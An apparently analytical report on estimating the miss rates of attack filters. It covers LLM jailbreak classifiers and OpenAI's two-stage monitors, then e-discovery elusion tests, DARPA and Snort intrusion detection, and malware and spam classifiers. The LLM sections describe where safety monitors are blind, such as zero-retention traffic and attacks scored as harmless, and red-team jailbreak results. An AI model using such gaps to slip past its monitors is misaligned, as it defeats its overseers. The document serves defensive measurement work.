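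Block rates are also a poor guide to which system is better. Cunningham and colleagues report that, of their four systems, the one with two separate classifiers refused the most production traffic (0.073%) and had the most vulnerabilities per query. But the final system, which had the fewest vulnerabilities per query, refused more traffic (0.050%) than the single classifier (0.038%) or the two-stage system (0.036%).

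A shadow deployment gives good evidence of how many ordinary prompts a filter would block. It gives weaker evidence about attackers, because the new filter doesn't block their prompts and they have no reason to change their attacks. It can still help reviewers find misses. In Anthropic's trial, a first stage that used little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Out of 10 million queries, that would be 550,000, of which the system flagged only 5,000. Reviewers could reasonably start looking for misses among the other 545,000, since the first stage had marked them as suspicious.

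### Ten million passed prompts

Suppose a filter blocks 800 real attacks and passes 10 million prompts. Reviewers read 10,000 of the passed prompts, chosen at random, and find no attacks. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 passed prompts could be attacks, or about 3,000 misses in total. The miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 79%.

The owner might report that at most 0.03% of passed prompts are attacks. This is a share of prompts, not of attacks, so it can be low even when the filter misses a large share of the attacks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn against confusing the two. In their example, 1% of all items are relevant, so an audit showing that misses make up at most 0.5% of all items guarantees only that the program found at least half of the relevant ones.

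To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the owner would have to rule out more than 42 misses. That would mean reviewing about 700,000 random prompts and finding no attacks, which would take one person nearly six years of full-time work at a minute per prompt. Traffic can also be much heavier. Jones and colleagues write that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. For one billion passed prompts, the same clean sample of 10,000 would be consistent with up to 300,000 misses.

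Reviewers can find attacks faster by concentrating on prompts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose they read 5,000 of the 100,000 highest-scoring passed prompts and find 10 attacks, then read 5,000 of the remaining 9.9 million and find none. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the general formula for samples like this. If reviewers read $n_h$ of the $N_h$ prompts in group $h$ and find $r_h$ attacks, the estimated number of misses is

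$$\hat M = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{r_h}{n_h}.$$

The estimate is $100{,}000 \times 10/5{,}000 = 200$ misses in the first group and zero in the second. But the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5,900 misses in the second group.

| Prompts read | Attacks found | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 0 | 0 to 3,000 | 0% to 79% |
| 5,000 from the highest-scoring 100,000 | 10 | about 200 | at least 20% |
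| 5,000 from the other 9.9 million | 0 | 0 to 5,900 | no estimate alone |
| Both groups together | 10 | 200 to 6,100 | 20% to 88% |

The estimate of 200 is also uncertain, because ten attacks in the sample are consistent with about 100 to 370 in the group. This widens the range for the miss rate to roughly 11% to 89%.

Reviewers still found attacks much more often by reading high-scoring prompts than they would have by reading at random. They found one attack for every 500 high-scoring prompts they read. If the 200 misses in that group were the only ones, random reading would find one in every 50,000 prompts, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain none about 82% of the time. But the upper limit on total misses is higher than before, because reviewers read only 5,000 prompts from the group that holds 99% of the traffic.

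Checking more high-scoring prompts would not lower the limit for the low-scoring group. A new kind of attack may well be in that group, since filters often give unfamiliar attacks very low scores, as Majhi and colleagues found with word-counting filters. A single attack in the low-scoring sample would represent an estimated 1,980 misses and raise the estimated miss rate from 20% to 73%.

The owner must also choose the score groups and sample sizes before seeing any labels, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the filter and the audit rules are fixed in advance. An owner who retrains the filter on the ten attacks needs a new sample to measure the retrained filter.

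### The same problem in law and medicine

Lawyers face this problem when they search millions of documents for those they must give to the other side. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, by the law firm Hunton, describes their usual check, the elusion test. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents the search left out, and the elusion rate is the share that turn out to be relevant. In the case Hunton discusses, a court ruled that the test was reasonable and proportionate. Reading 10,000 randomly chosen prompts that a filter passed applies the same test to the filter.

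Small elusion tests can give very wrong answers. In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses another 3,000, which are among the 100,000 documents it didn't return. Its recall, the share of relevant documents it found, is 25%. Recall corresponds to a filter's detection rate. If reviewers read 100 of the documents the search didn't return, there is about a 5% chance that they will find no relevant ones and conclude that recall is 100%. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to read fewer documents.

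*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for exaggerating the accuracy of such tests. It argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. The number 385 comes from the standard formula for a margin of five percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that estimating recall that precisely requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents, so the total sample must be larger when relevant documents are rarer. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the owner of a filter would need to read almost 4 million prompts.

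An elusion test can also overstate recall by sampling the wrong set of documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test estimated recall at 100%. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the software or earlier reviewers had classified each document, and the estimate fell to 64%. The elusion test had covered only documents that the software never showed to a reviewer, so it couldn't detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but courts in two large cases required samples from all groups of documents.

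A two-stage filter can have the same gap. If its owner samples only the prompts that the first stage let through, the sample will exclude attacks that the first stage flagged and the second stage released.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose first test was positive. The first test then appears to miss fewer cases than it does, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

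Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. Scaling the counts up to all patients, separately for normal and abnormal scans, gives 67 detected cases out of 117, or 57%. The owner of the filter above would make the same mistake if they divided the 10 known misses by the 810 known attacks and got a miss rate of 1.2% instead of at least 20%.

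The correction is unstable when reviewers find few misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected detection rate is 77% if two of the 40 patients biopsied after a normal scan have the disease, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. They found the same weakness in a published study of a test for a virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported 100% detection after correction, but one missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

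The standard correction also assumes that only the first test's result influenced who had a biopsy. Abuse investigators also use other information to choose which prompts to read. They may read a prompt that the filter passed because the same account had several others blocked, so the attack rate among the prompts they read can't be extrapolated to the rest of the traffic.

### Second detectors, investigations and reports

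Owners have several other ways to find misses, and each tends to overlook certain attacks.

| Method | Finds most easily | Tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | Common attacks | Rare attacks |
| Review by score | Attacks close to the threshold | Attacks the filter scores as harmless |
| Second, slower detector | Attacks that only the first filter misreads | Attacks that look harmless to both |
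| Abuse investigations | Repeated attempts from one account | Attackers who succeed at once or use many accounts |
| User reports | Prompt injections that do visible damage | Jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker |
| Outside disclosures | Methods whose finders want payment or credit | Methods that attackers keep for themselves |

A second detector that is too slow or expensive to run on every prompt before the model answers can still run later on the prompts that passed. However, it may make similar errors to the first filter. Suppose the first filter catches 800 of 1,000 attacks. The second detector also catches 80% of attacks overall, but only 60 of the 200 that the first missed. An owner who assumes the second detector caught 80% of the first filter's misses will estimate 75 misses and a miss rate of 8.6%, when the real rate is 20%. Capture-recapture also underestimates the miss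 rate here, at 7.5%.

Two detectors are less likely to share errors if they work differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared three classifiers on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. Two were separate language models, and the third was a linear probe on the protected model's internal activations. The probe's scores correlated less with one language model's scores than the two language models' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with that language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. But detectors with less correlated scores can still share errors. The probe was trained on labels from another Constitutional Classifier, so it could have learned the same mistake from an attack that fooled that classifier.

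Investigations often start from activity the filter has already flagged. In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, OpenAI says it analyzes an account more closely after its classifiers have flagged enough of that account's activity. This should work well against people who try many versions of an attack, because most of their early attempts fail, but someone who copies a working jailbreak from a private group may never be flagged.

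Outside testers can find weaknesses that internal reviews overlook. According to OpenAI, experts at CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to bypass its security protections. Such a finding proves that a weakness existed, but not how often anyone used it.

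OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent lists several sources from which its repair team gets jailbreaks, including a bug bounty, social media monitoring, and a search of biology-related queries in production traffic. The team checks that each jailbreak is reproducible and that OpenAI's systems missed it. The search of production traffic probably misses some attacks, since an attack that hides its biological subject may not be among the queries searched.

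### What developers have published

OpenAI has published detection rates for two production monitors in its system card for ChatGPT Agent and its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In each monitor's first stage, a fast classifier picks out content on a sensitive topic. In the second, a slower reasoning model decides whether that content is dangerous. The table's miss rates are one minus the published recall, and its last column is the share of the monitor's alarms that were correct.

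| System and stage | Missed | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, biology topic classifier | 4.0% | 73.7% |
| ChatGPT Agent, reasoning monitor | 16.2% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity topic classifier | under 10% | not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoning monitor, user prompts | 22.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoning monitor, model answers | 11.2% | 24.1% |

None of these is a miss rate for attacks in live traffic. OpenAI tested how well the topic classifiers recognised biology or cybersecurity in examples that resembled production traffic, but almost all content on those topics is presumably harmless. The labels were also synthetic, which probably means another model assigned them. If that model and the classifier both failed to recognise a disguised question about biology, the test would have counted the classifier's answer as correct.

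Experts labelled the examples for the reasoning monitors by hand, and OpenAI deliberately made those tests difficult by including borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitors may therefore do better on ordinary attacks. But the tests could include only past misses that somebody had found. The rates for the two stages can't be multiplied to get a rate for the whole system, because they come from different kinds of examples.

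OpenAI also paid for 1,375 hours of attacks on the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor before launch. Testers submitted 21 jailbreaks. Six worked on all six test prompts, and another 14 worked on at least four. OpenAI judged that, given its other safeguards, the jailbreaks didn't have to delay the launch, and said it would fix them.

In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes the same two-stage design but gives no detection rate for it. It tested the model's own refusals on real conversations with identifying details removed, and 97.8% of the answers were not unsafe. It chose some of the prompts from cases its classifiers had flagged, so the test probably had too few attacks that the classifiers score as harmless. OpenAI cautions that these tests don't represent production use. None of the three cards mentions a random review of passed traffic in its description of the monitors. Only such a review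 could give an upper limit on the total number of misses.

Flag rates on public collections of real conversations don't show how many attacks a filter misses in live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the single classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and it then refused 0.038% of production traffic. Production traffic might contain fewer attacks than WildChat, or fewer harmless prompts that look suspicious.

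### Privacy and reviewer mistakes

Some traffic isn't available for review. OpenAI offers certain customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't store their conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it runs classifiers on that traffic as it arrives and blocks high-risk content, but it limits later human review to services where it keeps data. Suppose 3 million of the 10 million passed prompts came from customers with zero retention. If reviewers found no misses in a random sample of 10,000 from the other 7 million, those 7 million could still contain up to about 2,100 misses, and the sample would put no limit on misses among the 3 million. Attackers who know that some services keep no data have a reason to use them.

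An owner could run a second detector on such traffic as it arrives and store only the number of alarms. Nobody could then check which alarms were real, so the count would include the second detector's false alarms and exclude any attacks both detectors missed.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimate. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the attacks they read, the upper limit on misses after finding none in 10,000 prompts rises from 3,000 to about 4,300. If they wrongly label one harmless prompt in 1,000 as an attack, the 5,000 low-scoring prompts in the earlier example would produce about five false discoveries. Each would count as 1,980 misses, so together they would add almost 10,000 misses that don't exist. A second reviewer should check every attack that the first one reports among the low-scoring prompts.

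Attacks that reviewers miss are harder to correct, because a second reviewer would have to reread everything. ACEDS notes that reviewers may be biased when they know all the documents they are reading have already been judged irrelevant. Mixing blocked prompts into the sample without marking them would remove that clue. The owner can also add known attacks to measure how many the reviewers recognise, though the result may be too optimistic for new kinds of attack. Reviewers also need to see the whole conversation to recognise gradual attacks.

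## What signature filters missed in antivirus and intrusion detection

Many antivirus products and intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and networks for break-ins, rely on signatures, which are patterns that match known attacks. Testers could therefore compare a product's results on attacks it had signatures for with its results on attacks that came later.

### How an attack gets its signature

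An analyst takes a captured attack, finds a part that harmless files or traffic seldom contain, and writes a pattern for it. In antivirus software, the pattern may be a sequence of bytes or a hash, which is a short code that is calculated from the whole file and changes if the file does. For network traffic, it is usually a rule that specifies a protocol and the content to look for. The vendor tests the pattern on harmless material and sends it to customers in an update. The customers' software then compares each file or connection with all the active patterns.

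Signatures usually have no threshold to adjust. An owner who wants fewer false alarms has to switch off the rules that cause them, and then misses any attacks those rules would have caught.

Until the customer installs the update, the attack usually gets through. Let $L$ be the number of days from an attack's first use to that installation, $F(L)$ the share of all its uses that fall within those days, and $m$ the miss rate afterwards. If no older signature happens to match, the overall miss rate for that attack is

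$$M = F(L) + \big(1-F(L)\big)\,m .$$

If 40% of an attack's uses come before the signature update and the signature then misses 2% of the rest, the overall miss rate is about 41%, and nearly all the misses come from the delay. If only 5% of the uses come before the update, the miss rate is about 7%.

In *Analysis of update delays in Signature-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2011), Gascon, Orfila and Blasco measured part of this delay for Snort, a widely used open-source intrusion detection system. They compared the release dates of Snort's rules with the dates on which software flaws became public. Most rules came out within 100 days of disclosure, and usually at about the same time as public code for exploiting the flaw. Software makers typically released a patch before the rule, so a signature mainly protects people who haven't installed the patch.

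These delays are measured from public disclosure. If attackers were already using the flaw, $L$ is longer than the published figure. The time customers take to install the rule also adds to $L$.

### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. It built a network that imitated traffic between an Air Force base and the internet, then launched attacks on it. In the first evaluation (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*), six research groups received seven weeks of data with the attacks labelled. They then ran their systems on two more weeks of unlabelled data containing 120 attacks, including types that were not in the training data.

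Lippmann and colleagues allowed ten false alarms a day and averaged the detection rates of the two best systems in each category of attack. These averages ranged from 63% to 93% for old attacks. For new attacks, they were below 25% in two categories, denial of service (which disables a machine or service) and remote break-ins by people without an account. In the other two categories, new attacks were about as easy to detect as old ones. The three best systems designed to cover all four categories completely missed nine of the 15 new attack types, including all four that the laboratory had invented for the test.

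Some missed attacks were conspicuous. Almost every system missed one that sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within seconds. Small changes to old attacks could also let them evade detection. Most systems missed a version of a known attack that differed from the training version in the size of the downloaded files.

The second evaluation had more new attacks and added Windows machines. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the best systems detected 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones, again with at most ten false alarms a day. The comparison covered 113 old and 45 new attacks. If the 19% is a pooled rate, it represents about nine attacks, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%. The whole interval is far below 72%, but the 45 attacks included repeated runs of the same types, so they provide less information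 than 45 different attacks would.

Lippmann and colleagues scored the systems generously. They counted only the attacks that each system was designed to detect, and they accepted an alarm at any point during an attack, usually with a minute's leeway on either side. For each attack type, they took the result of whichever system had detected it most often, regardless of false alarms. For 21 of the 58 types, even that system detected no more than half the attempts. Eleven of those types were new, seven were stealthier versions of old attacks, and three were old attacks in their original form.

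Many of the new attacks got through only because nobody had written a signature for them yet. A later analysis of the Windows attacks found that specific signatures could have detected all but two types, with far fewer than ten false alarms a day. Other misses had causes that a new signature alone wouldn't fix. Some systems didn't monitor the protocol the attack used. Others raised an alarm only when someone scanned the network quickly, so they missed slow scans.

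### How far to trust the numbers

McHugh, who worked at Carnegie Mellon's computer security group, the CERT Coordination Center, published *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a long critique of these evaluations that deals mainly with the first. The laboratory had generated its background traffic artificially, and McHugh found no published evidence that this traffic caused false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry many malformed packets and sudden floods of data that look like attacks but come from badly written software. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory hadn't considered including them.

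The simulated network also carried little traffic. McHugh examined four days of training data and found average rates between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 10 megabits per second at a university engineering school with around 1,000 computers. McHugh estimated that busier networks could produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day, which would turn ten a day into 100 to 1,000. Lippmann and colleagues themselves considered a system almost unusable if it produced hundreds of false alarms a day.

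McHugh objected to reporting false alarms per day rather than as a share of the decisions a system makes. The first evaluation had about 66,000 normal network sessions a day, so ten false alarms a day are 0.015% of sessions. But even a percentage depends on the unit, because some systems judge single packets and others judge whole sessions. Error rates for prompt filters have the same problem if one tester counts messages and another counts conversations.

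The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Each of the four categories had between 34 and 114 attacks across the training and test data, but in practice scans for weaknesses were by far the most common. In the first evaluation, the best system for detecting scans caught almost 97% of them, while the best system for remote break-ins caught less than 35%. A realistic mix could therefore have changed the overall averages considerably.

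These criticisms weaken the false-alarm figures and overall averages much more than the gap between old and new attacks, because both kinds of attack ran against the same background traffic. The test may still have overstated the gap, because the developers had spent weeks tuning their systems on labelled, scripted copies of the old attacks, which would make those attacks easier to detect in the test than in real use. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledged in the 1999 paper that the quiet, regular traffic might explain the low false-alarm rates, and they planned to check those rates on live networks.

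### Snort against attacks newer than its rules

A later test used Snort, a product that many organisations had installed, with an old official rule set written by its developers. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, ran 356 severe attacks against it, of which 173 were already known when the rules came out and 183 were newer. Holm calls the newer attacks "zero-days", meaning only that they were new to the rule set, although the term usually means attacks on flaws that aren't yet public.

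Snort detected an average of 54% of the known attacks and 17% of the new ones. Holm's more conservative estimate for new attacks was 8.2%, equivalent to 15 of the 183. This estimate accounts for how easily attackers could evade the rules that had caught new attacks and how prone those rules were to false alarms.

| Test | Known attacks missed | New attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 DARPA, denial of service and remote break-ins | about 20% | over 75% |
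| 1999 DARPA, four categories | 28% | 81% |
| Holm, Snort with old rules | 46% | 83% |

The miss rates for new attacks are surprisingly close, given how different the systems and attacks were. The rates for known attacks vary more, and Snort's is high enough to weaken the idea that filters miss attacks mainly during the delay before a signature is available. If 5% of an attack's uses come before the signature and the filter misses 46% of the rest, about 90% of all misses come after the signature. The 46% probably includes attacks for which nobody ever wrote a rule, so some of those misses still happened during the delay, but an owner can't assume that the filter covers an attack just because the attack is old.

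### Catching attacks that nobody wrote a rule for

Signatures sometimes catch new attacks because attackers reuse parts of old ones. In the first DARPA evaluation, the new ways of gaining administrator privileges exploited different flaws, but many ended by opening the same kind of command window. Existing rules matched that window's prompt in the network traffic. New scanning tools also resembled old ones, since most contacted more than 100 addresses or ports in a short time.

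The new attacks that Snort caught in 2014 had similar giveaways. Some requested files or commands already known to be sensitive, and others contained a type of filler code common in attacks on memory errors. A rule for any of these features can match an attack on a flaw that the rule's author didn't know about.

Esler, who worked for Snort's developer Sourcefire, wrote in *Re: Zero day attack protection* (2013), a message to the Snort mailing list, that when the company's analysts studied a new vulnerability, they quite often found that an existing rule already covered it. They called this "prior coverage" and added the vulnerability to the rule's references. Esler gave no figures and had an interest in the product, but Holm's results support the general claim.

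This practice also makes old rule sets harder to study. Someone who reads the updated references later could conclude that the analysts wrote the rule for the newer vulnerability. To find out whether the rule worked before anyone knew about that vulnerability, a tester needs the rule set from that time, which Holm used.

Broad rules can cause many false alarms. Lippmann and colleagues tested a simple system that counted occurrences of 30 suspicious keywords in network sessions. It detected fewer than 30% of the attempts to gain administrator privileges, even with 500 false alarms a day. The two best research systems detected roughly 60% to 70% with fewer than four false alarms a day. Adding better keywords and training a classifier on them brought the simple system close to the best two, but neither change alone closed the gap.

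Another approach is to learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. One such system in the first evaluation detected all 22 attempts to gain administrator powers on a machine with detailed logs, with just over ten false alarms a day. Two systems with handwritten rules detected 77% and 91% of the same attempts with less than one false alarm a day. Because there were only 22 attempts, the difference between 91% and 100% is two attempts.

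### Freezing an antivirus product

Antivirus testers can measure how often a product misses new malware without creating malware themselves. In a retrospective test, they update a product, freeze it and disconnect it from its maker's servers. They then collect malware that first appears over the following days or weeks, scan it with the frozen product and count the detections. Holm's test of Snort and the time-ordered tests of prompt filters described earlier have much the same design.

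Because the malware is newer than the product's signatures, the product can detect it only through an older pattern that happens to match or through general rules about suspicious files. However, some new files belong to old families. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 new files, of which 600 are slight variants of one old program and 400 come from new families. A product that catches all 600 variants and 40 of the others detects 64% of the files but only 10% of those from new families.

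The test also became less realistic as antivirus products changed. Many now check files against the maker's servers or watch how a program behaves once it runs, and an offline scan tests neither. Freezing a product for a month understates the protection customers get, because their copies update every day. Testers therefore increasingly run malware on connected, fully updated machines.

That comes closer to what a customer experiences, but the tester can't tell whether the product would have protected the first person to receive a file. If the product blocks the file, its maker may have learned about it an hour earlier from another customer.

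### Finding old misses in stored records

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws before the flaws are public. Both worked at the security company Symantec and used its records of files that appeared on 11 million computers. For known flaws, they took the antivirus signatures for files that exploited them, listed every distinct file those signatures had detected, and searched the older records for the date each file first appeared. If that date came before the flaw was public, they had found a zero-day attack.

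The search found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) reports that 11 of them had not previously been linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks began an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months according to eWeek. eWeek also reports that Dumitras contrasted the method with earlier work that relied on the dates when exploit code was publicly released. Those dates can be far too late if attackers already had a working version and kept it private.

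The 312-day figure could be too low or too high. An attack may have started earlier on computers outside Symantec's records, which would make its true duration longer. But attacks that lasted only a few days before disclosure were less likely to reach a monitored computer, so the sample may contain too many long attacks.

The search also gives a rough idea of how incomplete the public record was. If the 18 vulnerabilities were a random sample of all zero-days, the record missed an estimated 61% of zero-days (95% interval: about 36% to 83%). The actual share may well be higher, because the search could find only attacks that left a file in the records and for which somebody eventually wrote a signature.

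Security companies and governments also publish counts of the zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. These counts help track which products attackers target, but they aren't miss rates. Each flaw counts once, however many attacks used it. The counts also leave out attacks that filters blocked, so they don't provide the total number of attacks needed to calculate a rate. Existing signatures may have stopped some attacks on the counted flaws. A rise from one year to the next can mean that attackers found more flaws or that investigators got better at noticing them.

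### What prompt filters can borrow

Owners of prompt filters can use two of these methods almost unchanged. The first is to report separate miss rates for old and new attacks. At the miss rates from the 1999 DARPA evaluation, a filter would miss 33% of attacks if one in ten were new and about 55% if half were. Someone who sees only the average can't tell whether it rose because the filter got worse or because more of the attacks were new.

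The second is to search old records whenever someone discovers a new attack family. The owner builds a detector for that family, runs it over stored prompts and notes the earliest match. The family was in use by that date, and the number of matches that passed the filter gives an estimate of how many attacks the filter missed. Records of past fixes can then use that date as the start of the attack, instead of the day someone reported it. The search covers only stored prompts, so an owner with 90 days of records would find at most the last 90 days of an attack that had been running for 312 days.

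Signatures themselves transfer less well to language models. Malware authors can easily change a file, so a hash misses the next variant. But an attack on a software flaw still has to trigger that flaw, so an analyst can write a rule for whatever the attack must do, and a patch eventually removes the flaw. A person with a working jailbreak can reword or translate it with almost no effort, and the model may still respond in the same way. There is usually no fixed sequence of characters that every version must contain.

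If each wording appears only once, $F(L)$ is 100% for any delay, because a signature for that wording arrives too late even if the owner installs it within a minute. The delay is informative only when measured for a whole attack family, and like the missing mass, it depends on how narrowly the analyst defines the families.

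## What learned filters missed in spam, phishing and malware detection

A learned classifier can catch a new attack that shares enough features with old ones, even without a fixed sequence of characters to match. To measure how much this reduces misses, a tester would run a signature filter and a classifier on the same new attacks, at the same false-positive rate, before anyone updated either one. This comparison is difficult with commercial antivirus products because many combine signatures with learned models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests of classifiers alone, first on attacks like those in their training data and then on attacks that differ.

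### Android malware in date order

By 2018, published F1 scores for some Android malware classifiers had reached 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that such scores came from unrealistic tests, and proposed three rules. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, because a classifier could otherwise learn to tell them apart by date, for instance from functions that Android introduced between the two periods. The share of malware in the test set must match the share in real use. They put the real share at about 10%, based on estimates between 6% and 19%.

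They applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Two of the classifiers they tested were Drebin, which uses features of an app's code, and MaMaDroid, which uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another. Both the training and test sets contained about 10% malware:

| How the apps were split | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
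| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

F1 isn't a miss rate, but it does limit one. Its other ingredient, the share of alarms that are real, can't exceed 100%, so the miss rate $m$ can't exceed

$$m \le \frac{2(1-F_1)}{2-F_1}.$$

When apps were split at random between training and testing, Drebin missed at most about 17% of malware and MaMaDroid at most 29%. Over the two later years, their monthly miss rates averaged 52% and 80%. Drebin blocked roughly 1.5% of harmless apps in those years and MaMaDroid about 0.4%. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin on a set that was half malware, its average miss rate fell to 26%, but it blocked nearly 6% of harmless apps.

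The third rule matters as much as the first two. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test sets, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even though the training apps predated the test apps. A filter that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test.

To summarise the decline over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the area under time, or AUT:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1}{2} + s_2 + \cdots + s_{N-1} + \frac{s_N}{2}\right),$$

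where $s_k$ is the score in month $k$ and $N$ is the number of months. A filter that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in successive months has an AUT of 0.6, the same as one that scores 0.6 every month, so an owner also needs the monthly figures. A third classifier, a neural network, had the best AUT over the two years at 0.64, but Drebin did better for the first few months. Someone who retrains often might reasonably prefer Drebin.

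Retraining recovered much of the loss. Drebin's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82 when Pendlebury and colleagues added all of each month's apps, correctly labelled, to its training set, which took about 72,000 labels. Labelling only the 1% of apps that Drebin classified with the least confidence took 709 labels and raised the AUT to 0.71, more than half the full gain. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, so the small set would take about nine days and the full set 900. But as with prompts, labelling only low-confidence cases won't uncover attacks that the filter confidently scores as harmless.

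Even with every label, neither classifier regained its score on the random split. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, also reports that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. The real decline may be steeper, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out the 13% of apps in the source collection that only a few antivirus products had flagged. Those apps are probably the hardest to classify.

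### Files that every antivirus product missed at first

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, come closer to comparing commercial products with a learned classifier. They collected 3.2 million files first uploaded to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. VirusTotal scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a classifier on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 5.5% of the malicious files.

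A second test used 6,315 files that none of the products detected at first, but that at least five unrelated products detected a month or more later. A third used 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. These two tests used the same harmless files as the ordinary test.

| Malicious files in the test | Share of test files | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
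|---|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New families | 0.9% | not given | 0.90 |
| Missed by every product at first | 2.0% | 0.954 | 0.57 |

The last column comes from plotting the share of alarms that are real against the detection rate. It can fall just because malware is rarer in the test set. If a classifier had a 5.5% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate, 99% of its alarms would be real on the ordinary test, but only 66% on the set of initially missed files. The drop from 0.997 to 0.57 therefore exaggerates how much harder those files were to classify.

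AUROC doesn't depend on how common malware is, so it gives a fairer comparison. A harmless file outscored a malicious one about 0.3% of the time in the ordinary test and 4.6% of the time with the initially missed files, which is 15 times as often. (Joyce and colleagues also give the ordinary AUROC as 0.9949 in one place, which would make it nine times.)

The classifier detected new malware families more easily than the initially missed files. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90 for new families, even though they made up a smaller share of their test than the initially missed files did of theirs. A file from a new family may still behave like older malware, whereas the initially missed files had all evaded about 70 products.

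Joyce and colleagues don't report how many of the initially missed files their classifier would catch at a fixed false-positive rate, but the area implies a minimum. If the classifier had caught none at a 1% false-positive rate, the area could have been at most 0.46. The area was 0.57, so it caught at least 13% at that rate. The classifier therefore detected some malware that every product had missed, although some of those files dated from the training weeks and may have resembled training files.

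This doesn't prove that the classifier would miss fewer malicious files than the products overall. Joyce and colleagues chose these files because the products had failed on them, and a fair comparison would also need the files that the products caught and the classifier missed. They also label a file harmless if no product detects it in the later scan, so if the classifier catches a malicious file that every product still misses, they count that detection as a false alarm.

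### Spam in the order it arrived

Email researchers were testing learned filters in date order by 2005. In that year's spam track at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), 53 filters each received messages one at a time, in order of arrival. After each decision, the test software gave the filter the correct answer, as if the user had immediately reported every mistake.

In *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006), the best filter on the public collection of about 92,000 messages missed 1.8% of spam at a threshold that lost 0.1% of good mail, and 9.9% at one that lost 0.01%. The collection had 39,399 good messages, so only about four of them determined the 0.01% threshold. DSPAM, a popular open-source filter, missed 1.0% of spam and lost 1.0% of good mail at its own threshold, but it missed 88.8% of spam at the threshold that lost 0.1% of good mail.

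These low miss rates are for filters that kept learning. The next year, the organisers added a test in which filters received the correct label for each message only after about 1,000 more messages. In *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007), which tested nine filters on four collections, the delay worsened 34 of the 36 results. For the best filter on the English public collection, the chance of rating a good message as more spam-like than a spam message rose from 0.05% to 0.17%. The delay did limited damage, since the higher rate is still very low.

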